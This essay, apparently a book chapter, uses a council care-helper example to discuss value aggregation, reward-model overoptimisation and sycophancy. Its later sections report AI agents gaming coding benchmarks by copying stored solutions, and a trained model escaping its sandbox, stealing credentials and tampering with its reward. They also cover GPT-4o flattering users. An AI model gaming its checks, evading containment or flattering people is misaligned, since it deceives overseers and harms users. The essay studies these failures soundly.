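In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues from disagreement. He thinks it very unlikely that any existing moral theory captures the whole truth. Even if the council had found the true account of a good life, it couldn't convince everyone by evidence and argument, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live. The American political philosopher John Rawls called this the fact of reasonable pluralism. A helper built on the council's theory would impose it on residents who reject it, and Gabriel thinks that with a powerful technology this could become a form of domination. He therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles rather than trying to identify the true ones.

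One way is to look for principles that people already accept for different reasons, and Gabriel's best candidate is human rights. But the most widely supported rights mostly forbid things. They would stop the helper from drugging Joan, but wouldn't help it decide whether to ring her sister. Another way is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know who they would turn out to be. Residents who didn't know whether they would be Joan, a recluse or a man with dementia would probably insist on safety. Gabriel suggests more tentatively that they would want human control, and perhaps a system that does most for the worst off. But these are guesses about a hypothetical choice. People actually endorse the result of voting and public discussion, which gives it a legitimacy that imagined consent lacks.

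### Guidance that Joan has asked for

Paternalism means overriding or steering a person's choices for her own supposed good. Laukkonen and colleagues want AI to promote flourishing, but accept that their programme could become paternalistic. They distinguish "consented guidance", where a user authorises a system to help her act on her own deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", where someone else defines or enforces those goals.

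Suppose Joan tells the helper in April to nag her whenever she hasn't been out by Thursday, and in June it reminds her that choir starts at seven. Her neighbour Frank gets the same reminder because the council has decided that residents should go out every week. Joan, however, asked for hers and can cancel it. An inspector who read only the conversations couldn't tell the difference, so the council would need a record of who authorised each reminder.

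What a person consented to earlier can also conflict with what she wants later. If Joan tells the helper in June to leave her alone, the helper has to choose between what she wanted in April and what she wants now. She could say in advance how hard it should push, and her instruction could lapse after three months unless she renews it. Even then, somebody at the council has to write the default for residents who never give instructions.

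### Majorities that run in a circle

Residents can't settle everything separately, since the council has one budget and trains one helper. Suppose it asks whether the helper should give priority to freedom from pain, company or independence, and 300,000 people reply:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Freedom from pain | Company | Independence |
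| 100,000 | Company | Independence | Freedom from pain |
| 100,000 | Independence | Freedom from pain | Company |

Two thirds of residents prefer freedom from pain to company, two thirds prefer company to independence, and two thirds prefer independence to freedom from pain. Whichever the council chooses, 200,000 residents agree on an alternative they would prefer. If the council holds a vote between two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so the official who sets the order of the votes decides the result.

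Training on people's comparisons hides this circle. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, given unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks options by their Borda scores. An option's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Here each option gets two thirds of the vote against one rival and one third against the other, so all three tie. The scores would be the same if the residents had no preference among the three. Training on equal scores doesn't push the helper toward any of the options, so it keeps whatever priorities it had before anyone consulted the residents.

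A trivial change to the list can break the tie. Suppose an option gets one point from each group for every option that group ranks below it. The three original options then have 3 points each. If the council adds a slightly worse version of independence, which every resident ranks directly below the original, independence has 6 points, company 5 and freedom from pain 4, even though nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so this could easily happen in real training.

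In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule avoids all such trouble. He wanted a rule that turns individual rankings into a ranking for the group and meets four conditions:

1. It works for any set of individual rankings.
2. The group's ranking covers every option and contains no circles.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. The group's order of two options depends only on how individuals order those two.

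With three or more options, the only rule that satisfies all four conditions is dictatorship, where the group's preferences always follow one person's. Majority voting between pairs breaks the second, as the circle shows, and the Borda count breaks the fourth.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) draw the usual conclusion that the fourth condition should be relaxed. Many sensible rules then become available, but they can pick different winners. In one example with 23 voters, the Borda count picks option C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, picks A. Ranked Pairs, which breaks a circle by ignoring its narrowest majority, picks B.

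Conitzer and colleagues therefore want developers to choose the rule openly. A jury would rank several possible replies, a named voting rule would combine the rankings, and the developer would then train a reward model on the result. The rule also affects how easily people can manipulate it. Suppose three residents honestly rate a reply 3, 6 and 6, for an average of 5. If the first reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, closer to her true rating. The median stays at 6, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

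### The case against an exact objective

Arrow's theorem uses only rankings, which don't show how much people care. A helper could ask people to rate how much they care, but the council would then have to decide whether Joan's 7 means the same as Frank's. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, concedes that Arrow's assumptions may not apply to AI systems. He instead bases his case on the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's theorems about populations of different sizes, which apply even when the system has exact information about how well off everyone is.

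The simplest of these starts with a population whose lives are excellent, say 1,000 people at 90 on a scale where anything above 0 is a life worth living. The first step raises them all to 91 and adds a great many people at 1. This doesn't seem to make things worse, since everyone who already existed is better off and the new lives are worth living. The second step puts everyone at 2. If the added group is large enough, this equal population seems at least as good as the unequal one. The third step raises everyone to 3, which is plainly an improvement. Together, the steps imply that a huge population at 3 is better than the original 1,000. But most people also believe that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living. No complete ranking of outcomes can respect all four judgements.

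An exact objective function ranks every pair of outcomes, so it has to violate at least one of these principles. Eckersley points out that learning the function from people doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking. He would let the objective leave some comparisons open, or express them as probabilities, such as being 70% sure that one outcome is better. He also proves that leaving one comparison open is never enough to escape a circular ranking. If the council puts freedom from pain before company, and company before independence, it has already put freedom from pain before independence, so it has to leave at least two of the three comparisons open.

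Eckersley lists several options for a system when a comparison is open, including doing nothing, asking for human supervision, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better option, but he thinks none is ideal. For a helper in one person's home, however, asking is often easy. Joan can decide between company and independence for herself, without the city ranking them.

The population theorem is a weaker objection to Joan's helper than to a system that allocates scarce medical care, because arranging her evenings hardly affects who will exist. Eckersley conjectures that similar conflicts arise among goals such as freedom, knowledge and fairness. Some philosophers respond to the theorems by giving up one of the judgements, but he replies that it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a machine while people disagree so much about which to give up.

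### A constitution written by the public

In 2023 Anthropic and a research organisation called the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to write principles for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues report in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that the result is, to their knowledge, the first language model trained on principles collected this way. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never read or talked about generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people propose short statements and vote on them. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything that a set of principles couldn't change, leaving 275 statements.

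Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups by how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement $s$ by multiplying together the estimated chances that a member of each group $g$ would agree with it:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

They called this group-aware consensus, and the resulting cut-off was about 0.723. If one group is twice the size of the other, a statement supported by everyone in the larger group and 60% of the smaller group has 87% support overall but scores only 0.60, so it fails. A statement with 86% support in each group scores 0.74 and passes, although its overall support is slightly lower.

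Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's constitution put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad. The two models did equally well at language and mathematics, and raters found no significant difference in how helpful they were. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

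On political questions, the public's model matched Americans' answers slightly less closely than the other model did, whatever the Americans' political leaning. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model more often declined to give an opinion, in keeping with the public's wish for impartiality. If so, a constitution can reflect what people want from a chatbot without making the chatbot share their opinions. But the researchers did not directly measure whether either model followed its principles.

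Designers also kept a good deal of control. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, set the moderation rules, and admitted 95 ideas to match the number in Anthropic's constitution. They left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves "a kind of rule by the majority". The scoring lets a minority block a statement if it makes up about 28% of one opinion group, even when everyone else agrees. A smaller or more spread-out minority may not be able to do this. If 14% of each group rejects a statement and everyone else supports it, the statement scores $0.86^2 \approx 0.74$ and passes. Blind residents could easily be spread across both groups in this way, since they may agree with their sighted neighbours about most things.

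The method also fails to settle the question the council most needs answered. Suppose the residents' three rankings appeared as three opinion groups, and 90% of one group but only 10% of each of the others agreed that company should come first. That statement would score 0.009. Statements putting freedom from pain or independence first would score no higher, so the constitution would contain nothing about which of the three should come first.

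### Asking what people pay attention to

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute argue in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) that much of this disagreement comes from asking for the wrong thing. People submit slogans, or statements such as "The AI should be fun", which could mean almost anything. The researchers instead ask what someone pays attention to when making a choice that matters to them.

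If Frank says he values independence, an AI interviewer might ask about a time he acted on it. He might answer that after his stroke, he looked for ways to do each task himself the next time. Joan might say that company means having people who would notice if she fell. The interviewer writes each answer on a "values card". Other participants then read a short story about someone who moves from one value to another, perhaps from doing everything alone to choosing whom to rely on, and say whether that person has become wiser. If most say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one, making a map they call a moral graph.

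They tried this with 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics, on three deliberately divisive questions, including what a chatbot should say to a Christian girl considering an abortion. The graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small loop, and it left about 4% of conflicts undecided. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if others hadn't voted their value the wisest. Values from women who had themselves sought advice about abortion often rose to the top, although nobody had labelled them experts.

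This is encouraging evidence that people who disagree over slogans can agree on something more specific. But GPT-4 both interviewed the participants and wrote the stories, and it wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results. A council using the method could show half its residents an equally persuasive story in which the person moves the other way. The researchers left training a model on the graph for later work, so the trial shows what people thought of the process, not how a helper built on it would treat them.

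Separating values from passing wants also matters because user choice can entrench harm. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out that preferences can express addiction, social pressure or a fad just as well as something a person cares about. Joan might tell the helper never to mention going out again, and a helper that treated every instruction as final would help her become a recluse. Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value", which would record why someone wants something and how it fits with the rest of their life, but they say such models are still mostly theoretical. Designers using them would have less say over what a good life contains, but more say over which reasons count as values, since somebody has to decide that.

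### Keeping disagreement on the record

More recent work tries to preserve disagreement instead of filtering it out. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a process for writing constitutions for AI models that a country builds for itself, with Denmark as their example. A committee would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined (left open until the system is in use). To count as contested, a disagreement would have to survive informed discussion, come from a recognisable group, and concern values rather than facts. The constitution would then include the minority's wording alongside the main one, with equal standing. The same committee would draft both so that the minority's version is written equally well.

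For the council, this could mean a helper that puts companionship first by default but lets any resident choose independence or freedom from pain instead. People could also see from the record whether the same group lost at every review. Beltoft and colleagues tested the process on simulated citizens. The constitution stayed stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as good-faith members held three quarters of the committee's seats. On that evidence, the council should worry a great deal about who picks the committee.

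Few residents have time to debate a constitution every year. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform, already open to the public, where each AI agent deliberates on behalf of one person, starting from that person's views. Such a platform could include people like Joan who would never attend a meeting. But if her helper also represented her, it would be voting on its own rules, using opinions it had helped her form.

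### Many centres of decision

Laukkonen and colleagues want polycentric oversight, which would spread these decisions among many bodies. Developers would supply a broadly acceptable base model, and countries, communities and organisations would adapt it. In the city, tenants' associations, churches and carers' groups might each maintain their own version of the helper, within limits that protect every resident. Frank could leave a version he disliked, and a mistake in one version would not affect every home.

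But a local group can be as overbearing as a council. A resident who depends on her church for company may not feel free to reject its helper, so the right to switch helpers would need to belong to her personally.

Even helpers that serve their own users faithfully can produce a result that none of those users wanted. Suppose a surgery releases 60 appointments at eight each morning. People with minor complaints used to ring later or wait a day. Now 500 helpers ring at eight because their users would like to be seen soon, and the appointments go to whoever gets through first instead of to the sickest. Edelman and colleagues make the same point about AI systems that follow their operators' intentions perfectly while the operators' goals conflict with other people's. Conitzer and colleagues warn of conflict between AI systems that different groups have built to pursue different goals.

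Edelman and colleagues think AI systems should be able to reason as many people do, by asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. A helper that did this might hold back when Joan only wanted a repeat prescription. But it would be at a disadvantage against helpers that didn't, so residents would need a common rule, such as giving appointments to the most urgent cases first. They would have to agree on that rule, and if they ranked three possible rules differently enough, each could again lose a majority vote to one of the others.

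## Does stronger optimisation widen the gap between measure and goal?

A helper can pursue an objective gently or hard, whether officials or residents choose it. People who want to limit the helper and people who distrust every fixed objective both expect hard pursuit to do damage eventually. Theorems by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and by Marklund and colleagues show that, under strong assumptions, hard pursuit must eventually do damage. Experiments can test whether this happens in practice.

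A widening gap doesn't necessarily hurt anyone. If Joan's comfort rises only half as fast as her rating because of ordinary measurement error, the gap widens but she still gains. The dispute is over whether her comfort at some point starts to fall while the rating keeps rising. The answer may depend on whether optimisation gets stronger because the same system searches harder or because a more capable system replaces it.

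### A reward model in place of people

Tracing that whole curve with human judgements would be very expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It compared 100,000 pairs of replies and always preferred the one it scored higher. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and recorded how the gold model's scores changed.

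They did this by two methods. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ replies and the system sends the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised behaviour and the original, so that a larger $d$ means a bigger departure. Starting from 0, the gold score followed

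$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ determines the early gains and $\beta$ determines how quickly further optimisation erodes them. Each method has its own values of both. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to 0 at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to 0 at about 2.7 times that distance.

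Joan's helper could use best-of-$n$ sampling by drafting $n$ replies to each message. The divergence is then $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The true scores below use invented coefficients, with $\alpha$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.25 for a small reward model and 0.15 for a larger one.

| Replies drafted | $d$ | True score, small reward model | True score, larger reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
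| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.54 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.66 |

With the small reward model, the helper does best at about 150 drafts and has lost a third of its gain by 60,000, but with the larger one it is still improving at that point. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in their data, where $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. They had chosen the best-of-$n$ formula from experiments with up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is much better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards.

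More data also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and the council collected 1,000.

Gao and colleagues found that the gap between the proxy and gold scores was about the same for a language model of 6 billion parameters as for one of 1.2 billion. The larger model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. This counts against the idea that a cleverer system automatically exploits a flawed score more, although they tried only two sizes. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

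Their results are less encouraging for designers who rely on a penalty to keep a model close to its original behaviour. In their setup, the penalty worked like stopping the training early and didn't produce a better gold score at any given distance from the original model, so the council would still have to find the right point to stop. The results are more encouraging for designers who want to keep the objective open to revision. Under simplifying assumptions, retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons over $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score.

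The gold model was also flawed. One of the test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 drafts, the system answered "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100, it gave an answer about a tornado, which the proxy scored highly but the gold model scored at −0.34. With 30,000, it gave an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. A curve showing how well the answers met people's real wishes could therefore turn down sooner than the gold curve.

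Later work extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of data. In their model, it can't exceed

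$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread in true quality among replies, $K$ the limit on divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the chance that any given reply is relevant to the request. If $p$ is 0.01, the council's 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.5$\sigma$. Collecting six from every resident, or 2.4 million, raises the ceiling only to 4.6$\sigma$. Extra data therefore lets a designer optimise harder, but only a little. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

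### The car that never merges

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes agents trained on nine flawed scores in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. Some agents had networks hundreds or thousands of times larger than others. With five of the nine scores, the more capable agents did worse on the real objective, and with four of those five, their behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size.

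In one traffic simulation, the agent controls cars joining a motorway among simulated human drivers. The designers want short journeys but reward the agent for high average speed. Small agents merged and slowed the other traffic a little. Larger ones stopped on the slip road and stayed there. To see why stopping scores well, suppose 20 cars each have 10 km to go. If the last one merges and all 20 drive at 90 km/h, the average speed is 90 and the average journey takes 6.7 minutes. If it stops and the other 19 drive at 100, the average speed rises to 95. But if the stopped car waits an hour before driving on at 100, the average journey takes 9 minutes.

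The pandemic simulation used data from Austin, Texas. Each day the agent saw test results and could tighten, loosen or keep restrictions on a five-level scale. Its score covered health and the economy, while the real objective also included political cost. Larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, when intensive-care wards were still fairly empty. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this policy as a failure because people may rebel against restrictions when they see no sign of an epidemic.

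Someone who cared mainly about saving lives might call the larger agent's policy an improvement. The blood-sugar result is open to the same doubt, because larger agents reduced a diabetic patient's risk by giving more insulin, which was a failure only if the patient wanted the cheapest treatment. The stopped car is a clearer failure, because the driver on the slip road gains nothing from stopping.

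The usual checks would have given little warning. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between proxy and real reward in only one of the four cases they examined, the stopped car. The council's first month of data, in which ratings rose with sleep and appetite, would therefore not rule out a later collapse. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent, but each detector in their table performed close to chance on at least one task.

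Capability did no harm with the other four scores. In the Atari game, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible. The larger agents survived longer, so they earned more points in the real game. How capability affects the outcome depends on the flaw in the score.

### Rates that rose and then fell

Much of the recent evidence comes from coding tests, where reviewers can read an agent's commands and see how it passed. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, had language models review 3,810 passing attempts. They counted an attempt as a violation only if the record showed a way round the task, a deliberate choice to use it, and a connection to the grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, they found:

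| Model | Tasks with a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 of 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4 of 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 of 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 of 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 | 0% |

The most common trick was copying the correct solution from the project's version history. Up to GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, the figures are consistent with the concern that more capable systems find more loopholes. Sol gamed 70 tasks that GPT-5.1 had passed without a violation, while the reverse happened once.

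The two newest models break that pattern. Part of the fall in their cheating rates comes from how tasks are counted, because an agent that stops cheating on a task may fail it, which removes the task from the count. However, Fable 5 had cheated on 24 of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, so this explains only about 7 percentage points of the fall between these two Anthropic models. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better alignment, because the models may have had different access to the internet and to the stored histories. But on Terminal-Bench, another coding test, the rate rose from 1.5% for Fable 5 to 3.0% for Fable 5.1, though those percentages match one task in 67 and two in 67.

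When a model cheats often, a measurement of its ability can become nearly meaningless. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, when it excluded the attempts that involved cheating. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust.

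METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. A later model that misbehaved much less could be more worrying if it had learned to avoid detection, so GPT-6 Astra's zero might mean that it stopped cheating or that it hides its cheating. Hiding seems less likely here, because copying a stored solution leaves a trace in the record. A helper that comforts people could hide cheating more easily, since no single command would reveal it.

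How a model was trained seems to predict gaming better than how capable it is. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two Claude models completed over 86% of their tasks, more than GPT-4o, which gamed 0.9% of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model without R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. This is one pair of models, but it agrees with Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who compared four models before and after such training and found that gaming rose in all four.

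### Instructions and repairs

Developers can tell a model not to cheat, and this seems to work better on some models than on others. *Reward Hacking*, a web summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model), gives rates for tasks with no honest solution:

| Task and model | No warning | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
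| Coding, Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer screen, Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Using a computer screen, Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every comparison and responded more to the warning. Opus 4.6 cheated more on the screen tasks after being told not to, so a council should test an instruction on the model it is buying before assuming that the instruction helps.

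Designers can also close the loopholes. Luo and colleagues describe an earlier project in which one AI system looked for exploits and another blocked them, which cut the success rate of attacks on the KernelBench benchmark from 62% to 0%. Luo and colleagues also repaired three tasks themselves. In one, they removed the solution from the stored history but left a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere, and a model found it in one of seven new attempts. After they removed that copy too, models no longer reached the hidden material. In another, three models had downloaded a description of a robot that they were supposed to work out for themselves. Once the researchers blocked internet access, only one of nine attempts passed.

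These repairs are good evidence that stronger optimisation need not widen the gap when designers keep fixing the score. They worked because the designers knew exactly which information to protect. The council could use the same approach to stop the helper from skipping its nine o'clock question, but it couldn't relieve Joan's loneliness that way because a loophole isn't the cause.

### Less often but with worse results

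A falling rate of reward hacking doesn't guarantee less harm. If a new helper games its score a tenth as often as the old one but does a hundred times as much damage each time, the expected harm is ten times greater. Marklund and colleagues describe most past examples of reward hacking as benign, and expect the danger to come from competence. The boat that circled for points harmed nobody, and a more competent boat on the same course would have been just as harmless. A helper that controls heating and medicines could do far more damage.

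Gaming during training can lead to other misconduct. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's training environments that they knew were hackable. The model learned to cheat in training. In later simulations, it also broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It was willing to tamper with its own reward and gave dangerous advice to satisfy a grader. The model they started from never made unauthorised attacks, which is fairly strong evidence that the training caused them. Qi and colleagues tentatively suggest that reward hacking in training contributed to recent real incidents, including the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by agents OpenAI was testing.

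Qi and colleagues found no sign that the model was trying to preserve itself or to earn reward beyond the task in hand. It appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or no chance to gain reward by misbehaving, so its misconduct was hard to catch with ordinary alignment tests. This is also a bad sign for the council's design, which grades the helper every night at nine.

Newer models also do better on severity, but not by enough to settle the question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. In a simulated replay of a security incident involving Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, but still at "concerning rates". They took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave in a real one.

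### From answer keys to comfort

The council can't use any of these percentages to estimate how often Joan's helper would game its score in conversation, because rates can vary widely between tasks. Luo and colleagues cite METR's earlier finding that OpenAI's o3 gamed 30.4% of attempts on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another, perhaps because it could see how the first set was scored. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games and found that a model's tendency to exploit one kind of loophole did not predict its behaviour with another.

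Comfort might be harder to game than code in one respect, because there is no answer key to copy. It is also much harder to audit, because a reviewer can compare a copied solution with the original but has to judge whether a soothing reply helped Joan or only pleased her.

The nearest evidence comes from tests of reward models. *HARVE* (2026) gave eight of them pairs of answers, one good and one altered to exploit a known weakness. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs. Every model had at least one weak category. In hedge stripping, which removes cautious phrases such as "it may be", one model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time. The council's raters could easily train the same fault into a reward model, since a frightened resident may prefer to be told she is certainly fine. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than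 several smaller ones in most categories. Gao and colleagues' finding that bigger reward models resist optimisation better therefore holds within one carefully matched family, but may not hold for the model the council buys.

### A trial that could decide it

Most studies vary only the optimisation pressure or only the model, or use another model to judge success. A better test for comfort would vary both and use a measure of the residents' lives that no helper could influence or train on. In the test of understanding, nurses judge a helper as it searches through more and more plans. The council could extend this test by randomly assigning volunteers to one of two helpers, one much more capable than the other. Each helper would use best-of-$n$ sampling with 1, 100 or 10,000 drafts, and assessors who didn't know the settings would judge how the residents were doing.

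The main positions predict different results. If no fixed score is safe to pursue without limit, the assessors' judgements should eventually fall as the number of drafts rises, and a better score should only delay the fall. If capable systems act on what people meant, the fall should be smaller or absent with the more capable helper. If Gao and colleagues' result about model size carries over, the judgements should peak at about the same number of drafts for both helpers. The council could also give some groups a reward model retrained monthly on fresh comparisons, to see whether an open objective moves the peak.

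For others to use the results, the council would have to publish more than an exploit rate. *EvalSafetyGap* asks researchers to report what they counted, whether the system could inspect its scoring, how many independent runs they made, how they decided what was an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole. A low rate at the end of the trial might also be temporary. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) used a probe during training to track signs that models were learning to exploit the score. Versions that gamed the score less than 5% of the time but had high probe readings later gamed it about 37% of the time. Versions that already gamed it between 15% and 30% of the time but had low probe readings later reached 25%.

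The city is large enough for such a trial. If the assessors use a ten-point scale on which residents typically differ by about 2 points, the council needs roughly 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1-point difference. Six groups would take about 38,000 volunteers, fewer than one resident in ten. Rare but serious harm is more difficult to rule out. If nobody in a group of 6,300 came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,100, or about 190 people across the city.

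## Does comfort in the moment serve people over time?

In relying on its nine o'clock question, the council assumes that whatever comforts Joan tonight will also do her good over the years. Often it will. A warm flat and kind company are pleasant at the time and leave her better off afterwards, and a resident who answers 2 every evening probably needs something she isn't getting. But replies that please people by agreeing with them may not do them good. An AI system is sycophantic if it habitually sacrifices accuracy or its users' interests to agree with them or flatter them, and a score based on approval can reward this.

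### When approval joined the score

A rating doesn't show why someone gave it. If Joan asks whether she was right to shout at her sister after the funeral, she may rate a reply highly because it is wise or because it takes her side. If people approve of agreement even slightly more often than disagreement, then even though nobody asked for flattery, training on their approval will make a system more agreeable.

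In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

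A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose Joan wants to send her sister an angry letter. Reply A calls the letter brave, and reply B suggests sleeping on it. The primary signal scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores A at 0.9 and B at 0.5. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are

$$A: 0.2 + 0.7w, \qquad B: 0.6 - 0.1w.$$

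Reply B ranks higher when $w$ is below one half, and reply A ranks higher when it is above. Moving $w$ from 0.45 to 0.55 therefore reverses the ranking, even though both replies' scores on each signal stay the same.

OpenAI's checks before launch missed the update's sycophancy. The model did well on the standard test questions, and people seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares it with the old one. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and decided to trust the users' response. The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied on thumbs ratings, preferences and usage. The thumbs ratings were also part of the new training signal, and a model that had learned to please people would do well on both that signal and the A/B test.

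The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI saw that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to let behaviour problems block future launches, even when the metrics are good.

This is good evidence that a model can please users in a short test and still be bad for them, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery disappeared. It still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Disapproval may well be a better guide than approval, because people have more reasons to like an unhelpful reply than to reject a helpful one.

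### Being told that one was right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how agreement affects people. They first collected 2,000 Reddit forum posts in which people described a quarrel and asked whether they were at fault, choosing only cases where the forum had decided they were. Eleven leading AI models affirmed what the person had done in 51% of these cases on average.

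In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly gave them either a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed their actions, or one that didn't. On seven-point scales, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In an exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who got critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got sycophantic ones.

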